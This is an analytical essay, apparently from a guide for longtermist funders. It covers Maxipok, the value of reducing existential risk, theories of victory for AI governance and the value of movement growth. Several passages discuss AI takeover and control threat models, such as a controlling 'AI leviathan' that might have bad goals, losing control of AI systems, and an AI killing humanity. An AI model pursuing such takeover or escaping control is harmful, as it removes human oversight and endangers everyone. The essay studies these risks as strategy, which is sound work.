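Some readers objected that MacAskill and Assadi refute a stronger rule than Bostrom proposed. In MacAskill and Assadi's precise version of Maxipok, whenever the stakes for the long-term future are highest, an action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, they suggest that an action achieving 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact would have to achieve 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. But Bostrom called Maxipok "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion" in a passage that Tremlett (2025) quotes in *Announcing*. A rule of thumb can fail in some cases, as Maxipok does in the world-government example, and still be the best one available if it doesn't fail often. The example doesn't show how often Maxipok fails.

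The reader who pressed this objection also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, which says that most of the lock-ins that would take us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and people who followed Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. If this view is right, changes like the 5 per cent loss in the example are rare. It has about as much direct evidence as its rivals.

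A related complaint is that people who learn a rule is imperfect still don't know what to do instead. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. They list the rights of digital beings, the ownership of space resources and the survival of democracy through rapid AI progress. The list is useful, but anyone who wants to know whether space law meets the 0.1 per cent threshold has to estimate how much a better law would improve the next billion years. They don't say when work on such a law would do more good than another grant to prevent pandemics.

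Maxipok also has a political advantage. America, China and Russia might agree not to do things that could end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should govern the future. MacAskill and Assadi accept that reducing existential risk is still important but deny that it should be the sole priority, so a foundation persuaded by them might move only part of its budget away from existential risk.

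### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad, a philosopher, questions the size of the prize itself. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a simple model in which each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and the chance r of extinction is the same in every century. The expected value of the future is then:

> v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent per century, and 999 such centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

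Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for this century, plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, and those two add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth:

> (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

If the risk is the same every century, the value of halving it this century doesn't depend on how high it is. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to our chance of surviving the century, but the future we save is short. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds only one point, but the future is ten times as valuable. Both are worth half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, so a belief that the danger is very high doesn't by itself show that reducing it has astronomical value.

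We can apply this to Omar's estimate that a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk was worth ten million lives. If there are 8 billion lives per century and a 20 per cent risk in every century, the same reduction is worth 40 lives. That is still twice the 20 deaths that the bednets would prevent, but the difference is now small enough that an error in the other figures could reverse it.

Thorstad finds a similar drop in an estimate published by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. If that risk is 2 per cent per century, their method gives a cost of about 13 cents per year of life saved. The cost rises to $50 if the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent per century, and to $250 if the spending makes only the present century safer. The best global health programmes cost roughly $100 per year of life saved.

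The simple model is pessimistic in assuming that future centuries will be no better than this one. Thorstad also considers steady growth, where the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one, and faster growth, where it is a hundred times as valuable. With a 20 per cent risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v under steady growth and 4.5v under faster growth. With a 0.2 per cent risk, it is worth 50v and nearly 50,000v. Growth can therefore make reducing risk enormously valuable, but only if one thinks the risk is low.

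### What the time-of-perils reply needs

Many people who worry about existential risk don't think it will stay high. They believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end once we learn to manage new technology. If the period lasts for N centuries and the future after it is worth V_safe, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth:

> f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

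The first term is never more than v. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent cut when the risk during the perilous period is 20 per cent per century. The numbers are multiples of the value of the present century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
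|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore holds only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. To expect to survive another ten million centuries, Bostrom's billion years, we would need a later risk of about one in ten million per century. The reply is a bet that we will reach existential security, a lasting state in which existential risk is negligible.

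Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for making that bet. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. But India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so survival would be less than seven times as important to a government of everyone as it is to either of theirs, and the argument needs a much greater change. Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more and more on safety because they value extra consumption less. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources in the best way, but they have neglected these risks so far.

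He sets aside the argument that matters most to people working on AI, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of one entity capable of managing the risks. So the hypothesis could be true for a reason he doesn't examine. That transfer of control could also cause lock-in, so a donor who relies on the hypothesis should care about which entity takes control and what it wants.

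Thorstad's result lowers the value of both protecting the future and improving it, so it does not favour improvement over protection. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative increase of one fortieth. Making every century of the future one fortieth better would be worth as much, whether the future is worth four centuries or four million, because both changes multiply its expected value by the same factor.

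That holds only if the improvement is permanent. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, an improvement that fades by a tenth each century is worth about 70 per cent as much as a permanent one, because the expected future is short. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth only about 1 per cent as much. People who expect a very long future therefore need the most confidence that an improvement will be locked in before they put it ahead of survival.

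### The 2025 debate week

In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating whether the next person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving futures in which we survive. They placed their avatars along a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the first option. Tremlett, who organised the week, chose the topic partly because people in the movement had begun to talk less about longtermism and more about extinction, and he thought projects to improve the long-term future might get overlooked as a result.

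His closing post, *Best of*, presents the final vote as a picture. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because voters had different ideas of what they were voting on. A footnote defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if AI killed every human and went on to build a civilisation, that could count as survival. One contributor to EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* warned that this definition put most AI safety work on the side of improving the future, although people usually describe that work as preventing extinction.

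The comments on Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) support this. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and voted against prioritising extinction, even though he thought AI risk deserved the most attention, because he counted nearly all AI risk as a threat to the quality of the future. William Kiely ignored the footnote because it changed the ordinary meaning of the statement, and agreed fairly strongly. Participants' estimates of the risk also varied widely. In Tremlett's symposium, one participant put the chance of literal extinction this century, as defined, well below 1 per cent. MacAskill said 1 to 5 per cent for an event after which intelligent life would never return, and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said about 90 per cent if nobody stops the development of superintelligence.

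Many of those who favoured preventing extinction did so because they knew of no reliable way to improve the distant future. One voter thought improving it was probably more important but much harder. Tremlett added that he was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond ensuring it exists, because visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably look bad to him today.

On the other side, several voters doubted that the future would be good. One thought it would be bad on average, which makes K_b negative in MacAskill and Assadi's formula, so raising the chance of survival lowers the expected value. Others thought that improving the future was more neglected. MacAskill argued in the symposium that governments will spend more on preventing extinction as the danger becomes obvious, because voters want to live, whereas hardly anyone is trying to ensure that resources outside the solar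 system are used well. He also said that he had once been very sceptical that anyone could usefully work on AI takeover, and that years of research had proved him wrong.

That history is encouraging, but it is one successful case, and people are more likely to remember fields that succeeded than fields that led nowhere. A voter also questioned whether the work is neglected, since environmentalists, libertarians and nearly every other political movement want to steer humanity in a better direction. The reply was that very few of them are planning for a world with AGI.

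The forum user jackva thought the debate was a mistake, because few projects clearly serve one aim and not the other. Preventing an AI takeover, for example, would probably make survival more likely and the future better. A donor choosing among such projects may well rank them similarly under either objective, but the world-government case shows that the two can conflict. The case for grants on space law or the rights of digital minds depends almost entirely on the aim of improving the future.

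### Viatopia as an intermediate target

Tyler John, another participant in the symposium, described attempts to improve the long-term future, in deliberately cynical terms, as long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values. Anyone who works on this aim has to answer this charge, because people in the distant future can't object to what we choose for them.

MacAskill's answer is viatopia, a society that isn't ideal but is a good stopping place on the way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. People in such a society would hold many different views, argue freely and trade. They would avoid extreme concentrations of power and put off irreversible decisions until they understood ethics better. A donor could support these conditions without knowing whether the best future contains ten billion people or ten billion trillion.

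In Keeney's terms, viatopia is a means objective. It matters that people can still change their minds in 2200 because they will then be more likely to end up with a good future. This empirical claim may be false. People who argue freely might never agree, or might use their freedom to settle space as fast as possible. Somebody would also have to stop any group that tried to seize power, and an institution strong enough to do so everywhere might begin to resemble the world government that viatopia was supposed to avoid.

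Viatopia also leaves open how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of diversity and freedom. It counts against the strong world government because that government would make society less diverse and harder to change. Rejecting the government was right when the terrorists had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, but at 20 per cent, forming it was better by 0.15, even with the 5 per cent loss. A donor who adopts viatopia as her target still has to estimate both the risk and the loss before deciding which project to fund.

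## What would count as success for AI safety

A donor who adopts viatopia at least has a state of the world to aim at. People in AI safety more often describe their goal as a list of things to avoid, such as losing control of an AI system or having one help a terrorist build a weapon. A funder can't tell from such a list when the work would be finished, or whether two projects would interfere with each other. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, proposed that people in AI governance should first describe the state of the world they want and then work out how to reach it.

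### Theories of victory

In military planning, a "theory of victory" is a set of conditions that would count as winning and a broad strategy for achieving them. Convergence Analysis applies the phrase to AI and sets tests for both the conditions and the strategy.

The end state has to provide existential security, meaning that the risk from AI stays negligible for a very long time. It also has to leave humanity free to change course, so a safe but permanent tyranny fails. The strategy for reaching it has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop work voluntarily tomorrow. It also has to give people something to do, so it can't rely on the chance that AI progress hits an unexpected technical barrier.

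A theory of victory should also work whether powerful AI arrives soon or late, and whether it is easy or hard to control. No single plan is likely to do that, so Convergence Analysis expects a set of conditional plans, with a different end state or strategy for each scenario.

To put a number on "negligible", Convergence Analysis suggests an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the risk is constant, an expected 1,000 years before failure still means a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe every century. An expected 500 years means 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that Thorstad assumed for the dangerous period. So the standard makes sense only for a temporary period in which people work out something safer. Convergence Analysis allows for this, since it also accepts a state that is secure for long enough to let humanity plan its future carefully.

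### Three candidate end states

The simplest candidate for success is a moratorium, an international agreement that stops anyone developing AI beyond a set threshold. In an essay that Convergence Analysis quotes, Anthony Aguirre argues that humanity could get nearly all the benefits it wants from weaker systems and could build stronger ones later, once it knew they were safe. Yudkowsky's version has no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every AI chip sold, lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved, and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

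A moratorium that held would pass both tests for an end state. But it would be hard to maintain, because governments fear that their rivals will cheat and AI is too useful to give up easily. Yudkowsky's falling limit also has no obvious stopping point. If algorithms keep improving, a dangerous system might one day run on a laptop, and inspectors would then have to control personal computers as well as data centres. A ban that covers only data centres might work for a decade or two, but it would gain time rather than provide an end state.

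Convergence Analysis looks to nuclear weapons for a precedent. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the bomb became a threat to civilisation only later, with hydrogen weapons and large arsenals. An agreement might therefore have worked even after Hiroshima. Niels Bohr tried to arrange one through Roosevelt and Churchill. Albert Einstein called for a world government, as did Edward Teller at one point, though he later developed the hydrogen bomb. They all failed, and AI would probably be harder to control. Bombs have no everyday use and weapons programmes are fairly easy to see from a satellite, whereas AI is useful for almost everything and a thief can copy a finished model. But the builders of the bomb didn't have to fear that it would act against them, while a government that expected to lose control of its own AI would have a selfish reason to stop.

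The second candidate is an AI leviathan, Convergence Analysis's term for a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. Several states might create it together, or the first developer might impose it on everyone. Bertrand Russell proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in 1945. He wanted the United States to use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, even if that meant one or two short wars. Einstein replied that even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins.

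A leviathan would solve the enforcement problem if it did what its builders wanted. To decide whether to build one, we should compare its chance of success with that of a moratorium without it, allowing for the possibility that the people in charge of a perfectly obedient AI abuse it. Convergence Analysis instead suggests that the AI isn't worth the risk if it is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. Suppose the AI has a 40 per cent chance of having bad goals and a moratorium has a 30 per cent chance of lasting. This rule would reject the AI, although its chance of being safe is 60 per cent, twice the moratorium's chance of working.

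They might also make a mistake that nobody can undo, so the writer Samuel Hammond favours a "bounded" leviathan that stays under human control. But a would-be tyrant can try to become one of the people able to switch it off.

The third candidate is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and developers would speed up technologies that protect people, such as better vaccines and software security, and hold back those that favour attackers, until defence was permanently ahead. No technology would be off limits forever. But companies mostly earn money from general capabilities, so governments would have to pay for the defensive work. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive, since a system that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. And if slowing down offensive technologies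 needs an international agreement, the plan has the same weakness as a moratorium. Convergence Analysis thinks it may work best combined with another strategy.

One reader proposed a fourth candidate, in which a few powers get along or deter each other. Another replied that such a balance wouldn't last through a period of rapidly improving AI. Convergence Analysis had already rejected the nuclear version of this idea, because mutual deterrence is only as reliable as the leaders on each side.

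### When one strategy gets in the way of another

Suppose a company builds an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in the software of hospitals, banks and power stations, and lets anyone download it so that even a small hospital can use it. A supporter of defensive acceleration would consider this a nearly ideal project. A supporter of a moratorium would object that thousands of people will copy a powerful model that nobody can recall. Someone who hopes for a single controlling AI would also object, because the project would help possible rivals to that AI.

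A second project would set up an international register of advanced AI chips. Inspectors need one to enforce a moratorium, and a controlling agency could use it to find secret data centres. But it would add cost and delay for small companies that make defensive tools.

We assume that each strategy has some chance of leading to a secure end state and that at most one will succeed, so we can add the chances. These figures are invented.

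| | Moratorium | Single controlled AI | Defence stays ahead | Total chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 10% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Free security system | 6% | 4% | 14% | 24% |
| Chip register | 13% | 6% | 9% | 28% |

A funder who thinks only about defence would pay for the security system and oppose the register. One who counts every route to security would do the opposite. Both might describe their objective as "making AI safe", and comparing evidence about how many hospitals the system protects wouldn't reveal their disagreement.

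When no theory of victory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis advises funders to prefer work that helps several of them, such as raising public awareness or strengthening organisations that work on AI governance. If there is little work of that kind, it advises putting all funding into one theory or a few compatible ones. But raising public awareness may not help different theories equally, because voters who learn that AI is dangerous might demand either a treaty or that their own country build advanced AI first.

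Most funders want more than a secure end state for AI, because other dangers continue while AI is delayed, as in Binder's model. AI could help protect people from those dangers. Convergence Analysis accepts that if two plans do equally well on AI risk, we should prefer the one that brings the benefits of advanced AI sooner.

### Can anyone describe the end state in advance?

One objection is that safety is a process. Airlines keep reducing the risk of crashes without ever considering the work finished, and perhaps people should manage AI in the same way. Convergence Analysis replies that any existential risk we fail to make negligible will eventually lead to catastrophe. This is true if the risk stays constant. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 500 years is less than 1 per cent. But if the risk starts at 2 per cent a year and falls by a twentieth every year, the chance that a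 catastrophe ever happens is only about 33 per cent. People could survive by steadily improving safety, without knowing what the final arrangement would look like. Defensive acceleration seems to be a plan of this kind, since the defenders could never stop working.

Convergence Analysis compares planning for AI to chess, where a beginner finds it easier to learn one reliable opening than to memorise every trap. The analogy is limited because the rules of chess are fixed, whereas nobody knows what a superintelligent system could do. A treaty that looks secure today might depend on a mistake about what such a system can hide from inspectors. This objection is a version of Lindblom's complaint that people discover what they want from the options in front of them.

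Some researchers respond by writing their plans in much more detail. *AI 2040: Plan A* by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, which Lawfare discussed with its lead author, describes how governments could delay superintelligence. They test ideas by "scenario scrutiny", tracing step by step what would happen if somebody tried them. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. A detailed plan can be wrong in more places than a vague one like "make AI go well", but readers can find its mistakes.

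A funder might reasonably say that a theory of victory can be useful even if it gets the final arrangement wrong, because even a rough one would have shown her that the free security system and the moratorium conflict. She would have more trouble if she treated the sketch as settled and refused to fund anything outside it.

### What specialists would fund

Many funders choose among more modest aims, such as a new licensing law or better tests of what a model can do. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* calls an aim an "intermediate goal" if it is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a single project. An example from global health would be developing a cheaper malaria vaccine. Intermediate goals are means objectives, and whether they are worth pursuing depends on the end state they are supposed to lead to.

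In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 replied. Respondents described their own theory of victory, said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and could suggest other goals. The survey also covered the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI and when respondents expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a huge scale.

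MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced the survey on behalf of the team, but did not say in their post which goals had the most support or where respondents disagreed. They put a summary of the results in a folder, which people at first had to ask to see, and set a policy on what readers could share. In July 2023 they opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the policy. Restricting what readers could share may have been sensible for sensitive strategic opinions, but it makes the findings harder to use in public arguments about what to fund.

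The replies also may not represent the views of everyone invited. If 60 per cent of the 107 respondents supported a goal, support among all those invited could be anywhere from 28 to 81 per cent, depending on the views of the 122 who did not reply. The survey is now almost four years old. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later warned that it predated ChatGPT and might seem to have odd omissions, since new political opportunities had opened up.

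In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies developing artificial general intelligence should do. The experts overwhelmingly supported assessing risks before releasing a model, testing for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders audit models, restricting how people use them, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. But it is easier to agree that companies should allow audits than that the next million dollars should go to promoting them. Audits are also compatible with all three theories of victory, so an expert could support them without choosing between a ban, a controlling AI and better defences.

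Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, explained in 2021 why intermediate goals were so hard to choose. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other experienced people in the field, he reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. They didn't even agree on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. He therefore funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, along with training and a few aims he thought were clearly good, such as some kinds of alignment research. A reader objected that hardly anyone had tried the obvious first steps, such as listing the plausible goals and looking for agreement. Rethink Priorities then did much of this through a survey, which can show only what specialists believe.

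By 2023, Muehlhauser had identified twelve policy goals that he thought would probably help, which he listed in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. He generally thinks the US regulates too much, but he makes an exception for AI because half of the field's own experts think it could plausibly lead to something as bad as human extinction. He also warned that his list depended on a particular view of how AI would develop and that he might easily change his mind. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh still finds near-term policy confusing, apart from two recommendations. Marsh writes that some proposals look excellent until you trace their consequences through a scenario.

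### Counting progress in log-odds

A funder who has chosen an end state still has to decide how to count partial progress towards it. In April 2022 Yudkowsky, who by then thought humanity was almost certain to lose, suggested measuring progress by the log-odds of survival. He called this "dignity", in a post that was partly an April Fool's joke but meant this part seriously. If p is the probability of survival, then:

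> log-odds in bits = log₂(p / (1 − p))

One bit is a doubling of the odds. The next table compares four improvements of one percentage point, assuming that 8 billion people would otherwise die.

| Chance of survival | Bits gained | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1.01 | 80 million |
| From 10% to 11% | 0.15 | 80 million |
| From 50% to 51% | 0.06 | 80 million |
| From 98% to 99% | 1.01 | 80 million |

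Someone who counts deaths, as Ruth does, should pay the same for each of these improvements. A funder who paid by the bit would pay nearly 18 times as much for the first as for the third. If that funder could also buy bednets, her AI safety budget would depend on how pessimistic she was, even when the number of lives at stake was the same.

Probability and log-odds always rank guaranteed improvements from the same starting point in the same order, because log-odds rise whenever probability does. They can disagree when the result is uncertain. Suppose one policy would give humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival, while another has an even chance of leaving us with a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. The second policy gives a higher overall chance of survival, 25.5 per cent, but its average log-odds are −3.3 bits, against −2 for the first. Maximising average log-odds would therefore mean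 choosing the first policy, even though humanity is less likely to survive under it.

The scale is still worth using when success needs many contributions. For example, ten projects might each double the odds of survival.

| Projects completed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

The first project adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, although each multiplies the odds by the same amount and the order is arbitrary. Measuring progress in bits gives them equal credit. This is useful for a researcher who works on an early part of the problem and expects other people to do the rest. If nobody does, her project was worth only one percentage point. The example also assumes that a project multiplies the odds by the same amount wherever it comes in the sequence, and nobody has shown that AI safety research works like that.

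Yudkowsky also had a psychological purpose. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* describes three ways to keep working when survival looks hopeless: change your psychology, change your beliefs by finding hope, or change your goal to one on which you can make progress. Yudkowsky chose the third, which the post warns is risky. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepts the log-odds aim for the sake of argument but finds the talk of dignity depressing. He prefers to look, as a card player would, for the few draws that could still win the game.

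Both ways of talking might help motivate people. But a funder dividing money between projects should convert the bits back into probabilities, since she is trying to increase the chance of survival.

### What a slower pace is for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories when the list was copied that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter too, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

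The signatories think their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that this is not a call to stop or pause. Yet an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) took it as a request to slow down until people can be sure they can control the models. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

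The signatories want tools because no company can safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. The tools are therefore a means to a slower pace, which is itself a means to something else. In the letter, the signatories answer Keeney's question, "why is that important?", by saying that society may need time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. These jobs needn't finish together. Many people would add a fourth, giving the public time to decide what it wants. The jobs fall roughly into three groups, each with its own condition for speeding up again.

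| What the time is for | When to speed up again | How the time could go to waste |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | Researchers can show that the next generation of systems will stay under control | Companies keep improving their algorithms while safety research stands still |
| Institutions | Inspectors can detect a dangerous project and governments can stop it | Governments relax because the immediate danger has passed |
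| Public deliberation | People have had a fair chance to debate the technology, and most accept the plan | The debate never ends, or a few companies dominate it |

Three people could sign the same letter calling for a slowdown in AI development and still disagree about when it should end. Suppose governments slow development for two years. By the end, researchers have a reliable test for whether the next generation of systems will obey its developers, but no country has inspectors and most voters oppose going further. The signatory who wanted time for technical work should now be willing to speed up. The one who wanted better institutions should wait, because a careless company could skip the test. The one who wanted public consent should wait even if every company's systems pass.

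They should also spend money differently during those two years. The first would fund research on controlling AI, the second would train inspectors and develop ways to verify a treaty, and the third might organise citizens' assemblies. In Bostrom's model, a slowdown that nobody used would lead to more deaths without making the eventual launch safer.

A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in 2025 was clearer about when to resume. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed it. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement doesn't specify how much agreement counts as broad or who would measure it, but a successful safety test clearly wouldn't be enough.

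The purposes matter even among people who support the 2026 letter. One endorser, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, estimates a chance of around 40 per cent that the outcome is about as bad as human extinction, and a further 30 per cent chance of a future worth less than 5 per cent of a truly great one. Technical work might deal with much of the first danger, but it would do less about the second, because people could use perfectly obedient AI to build a mediocre future. Someone with those beliefs has a strong reason to want time for deliberation as well as technical work.

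Governments have already delayed some AI systems for reasons unrelated to any of these purposes. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures held back finished models but didn't require anyone to stop developing the next ones. Anthropic restored access without having to show that voters approved or that an international inspectorate was ready.

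Muehlhauser's question of whether slower progress reduces the risk also remains open. The signatories can partly avoid it by asking only for the ability to slow down, which can be valuable before we know whether to use it. But monitoring chips and research, which would help enforce a moratorium, might also help one government gain control of everyone else's AI. Slowing down could also delay defensive technology along with the dangerous kind.

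Fist, Khan and colleagues take a more cautious approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find some empirical support for the letter's claim of rapid progress towards automated AI research, and offer policies that governments should be unlikely to regret even if some of the letter's other claims prove wrong. These policies suit a government that hasn't decided how fast AI should develop. If that government ever used its power to slow AI down, it would still need a condition for resuming. It would be better to agree on that condition beforehand, when companies and officials don't yet know whose project the delay will hurt.

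## What movement building is meant to achieve

Movement builders aim to recruit people their cause will need, such as AI safety researchers and inspectors for a government that slows AI down. Lena's student group, for example, recruited ten students for $100,000. Many people in effective altruism think that recruiting does more good than spending the same money on the work itself. The argument for this is strong in theory, but it doesn't specify what the recruits should achieve, and recruiting organisations have given different answers.

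### The multiplier argument

A donor who gives $1,000 to a malaria charity buys $1,000 worth of nets. Suppose she gives it instead to a group that persuades other people to donate $6,000 to the same charity, and that they would otherwise have spent the money on holidays. She has then bought six times as many nets. *Growing effective altruism* cites estimates of about $6 per dollar for Giving What We Can and over $13 for the German fundraiser Effektiv Spenden, both of which leave out money that people would have given anyway. The same reasoning applies to careers, and in general:

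> value of a programme = people changed × chance that each would not have changed anyway × gain per person

A movement-building programme beats direct work if the extra work it leads people to do is worth more than what the same money would achieve directly. So the programme has to reach enough people, enough of them must be people who would not have acted without it, and what they do afterwards has to be roughly as good as what the donor would otherwise have funded.

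The result can vary greatly with the estimate of the middle term. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that Giving What We Can collected 203 pledges at CEA's conferences in 2024, more than half of them trial pledges, and expected them to bring in $9.8 million over the donors' lifetimes. If a trial pledge counts as a tenth of a full one, that is about $100,000 for each full pledge. A year later, CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* valued a full pledge at $15,000. The later figure covers only giving that would not otherwise have happened, which probably explains much of the difference. CEA has not yet estimated how many of the people who pledged at its conferences would have pledged anyway.

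The last term has no value until someone says what counts as a gain. Ruth valued each of Lena's ten recruits at 1.6 deaths prevented, while Omar valued each at about 500,000 lives. Lena counted only recruits, so she couldn't tell whether the group had done any good. The gain can also be negative. A funder who thinks AI companies make a disaster more likely will count it as a loss when a recruit takes a job at one.

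### The meta trap

Wildeford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*, published under the name Peter Hurford, worried about the reasoning that if recruiting a donor is better than donating, recruiting a recruiter should be better still. "Meta" work is the movement's term for helping other people do good rather than doing it directly. He describes a plan that he had funded in some form himself. A donation pays a staff member, who finds volunteer mentors, who advise new university groups, whose members graduate and give to GiveWell's charities.

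Wildeford counts five steps between the donation and anyone it helps, and the plan fails if any step fails. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of working, the plan works about a third of the time, so when it does work it has to multiply the donation by more than three to beat giving directly. At 60 per cent per step, the plan works 8 per cent of the time and the multiplier has to be about 13. Wildeford thinks such plans can still be worth funding, but he wants people to be more sceptical of them with each added step.

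A worse failure can occur if the new groups tell their members that the best thing they can do is start more groups. As a student, Wildeford joked about "Club Club", whose only activity would be recruiting for Club Club. A movement of 100 people that doubles every year has 3,200 members after five years, but it has helped nobody if those members have only recruited.

Growing first can make sense. If those 3,200 people all switched to malaria, in about two months they would have done more work on it than a group of 100 had done in the whole five years. Jeff Kaufman, whom Wildeford quotes, doubts that a movement built for growth could make that switch. By then its leaders would be the people who were best at recruiting. They would also need a reason to stop recruiting, and only a further objective can provide one, because a movement whose goal is its own size always has more people to recruit.

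One reader replied that people are usually biased against indirect work because its results are hard to see, even though much of modern progress came from having fewer people grow food and more people improve how it is grown. That fairly answers anyone who thinks recruiting isn't real work, but it doesn't help a recruiter decide when to stop. Wildeford aimed to split his donations equally between movement building and GiveWell's charities, though he wasn't sure that half was right. He also admitted that he and others had sometimes given to movement building to avoid the hard job of deciding which cause was best.

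### When growth helps and when it harms

A recruit may be worth far more than her own work, because she brings in others. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, imagines a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten a day and will eventually level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead of schedule, and it stays a day ahead until it levels off:

> extra work = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

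This comes to 90,000 days of one person's work, or about 250 years, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of work. If the movement levels off at 20,000, each recruit is worth only about 2.5 years. If it reaches 10 million, each is worth about 2,500 years.

The calculation assumes that members bring in most new members. If people join mainly because of outside events, such as news about AI, an extra recruit today speeds up growth much less. Growth also has little value when a job needs only a certain number of people, as with raising money for one building. Speed matters most when nearly everyone will accept an idea once they hear it, as with removing lead from consumer products.

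Most large movements end up in lasting controversy, in which case growing faster can do harm. Suppose a publicity stunt brings in 300 people and puts a movement heading for a million members a month ahead, but permanently puts off 1 per cent of those who might have joined. The month gained adds about 81,000 years of work. But the 10,000 lost members would have done 10,000 years of work every year once the movement levelled off, so about eight years after that point the stunt has done more harm than good. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt thinks that improving people's opinion of effective altruism is at least as important as making it better known.

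Cotton-Barratt estimated that an additional member was worth about $300,000 of direct work, using numbers he called "basically pulled out of my head". He would have been mildly surprised if the numbers were wrong by much more than a factor of ten, but an early reader of his draft would not have been surprised by an error that large.

In 2017 he added that larger movements spend more effort on coordination. Doubling a movement's size may therefore add much less than double the value, and for some problems the ideal community could be quite small. EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* also warns that a rapid influx of people with particular interests could slowly turn the whole movement towards those interests.

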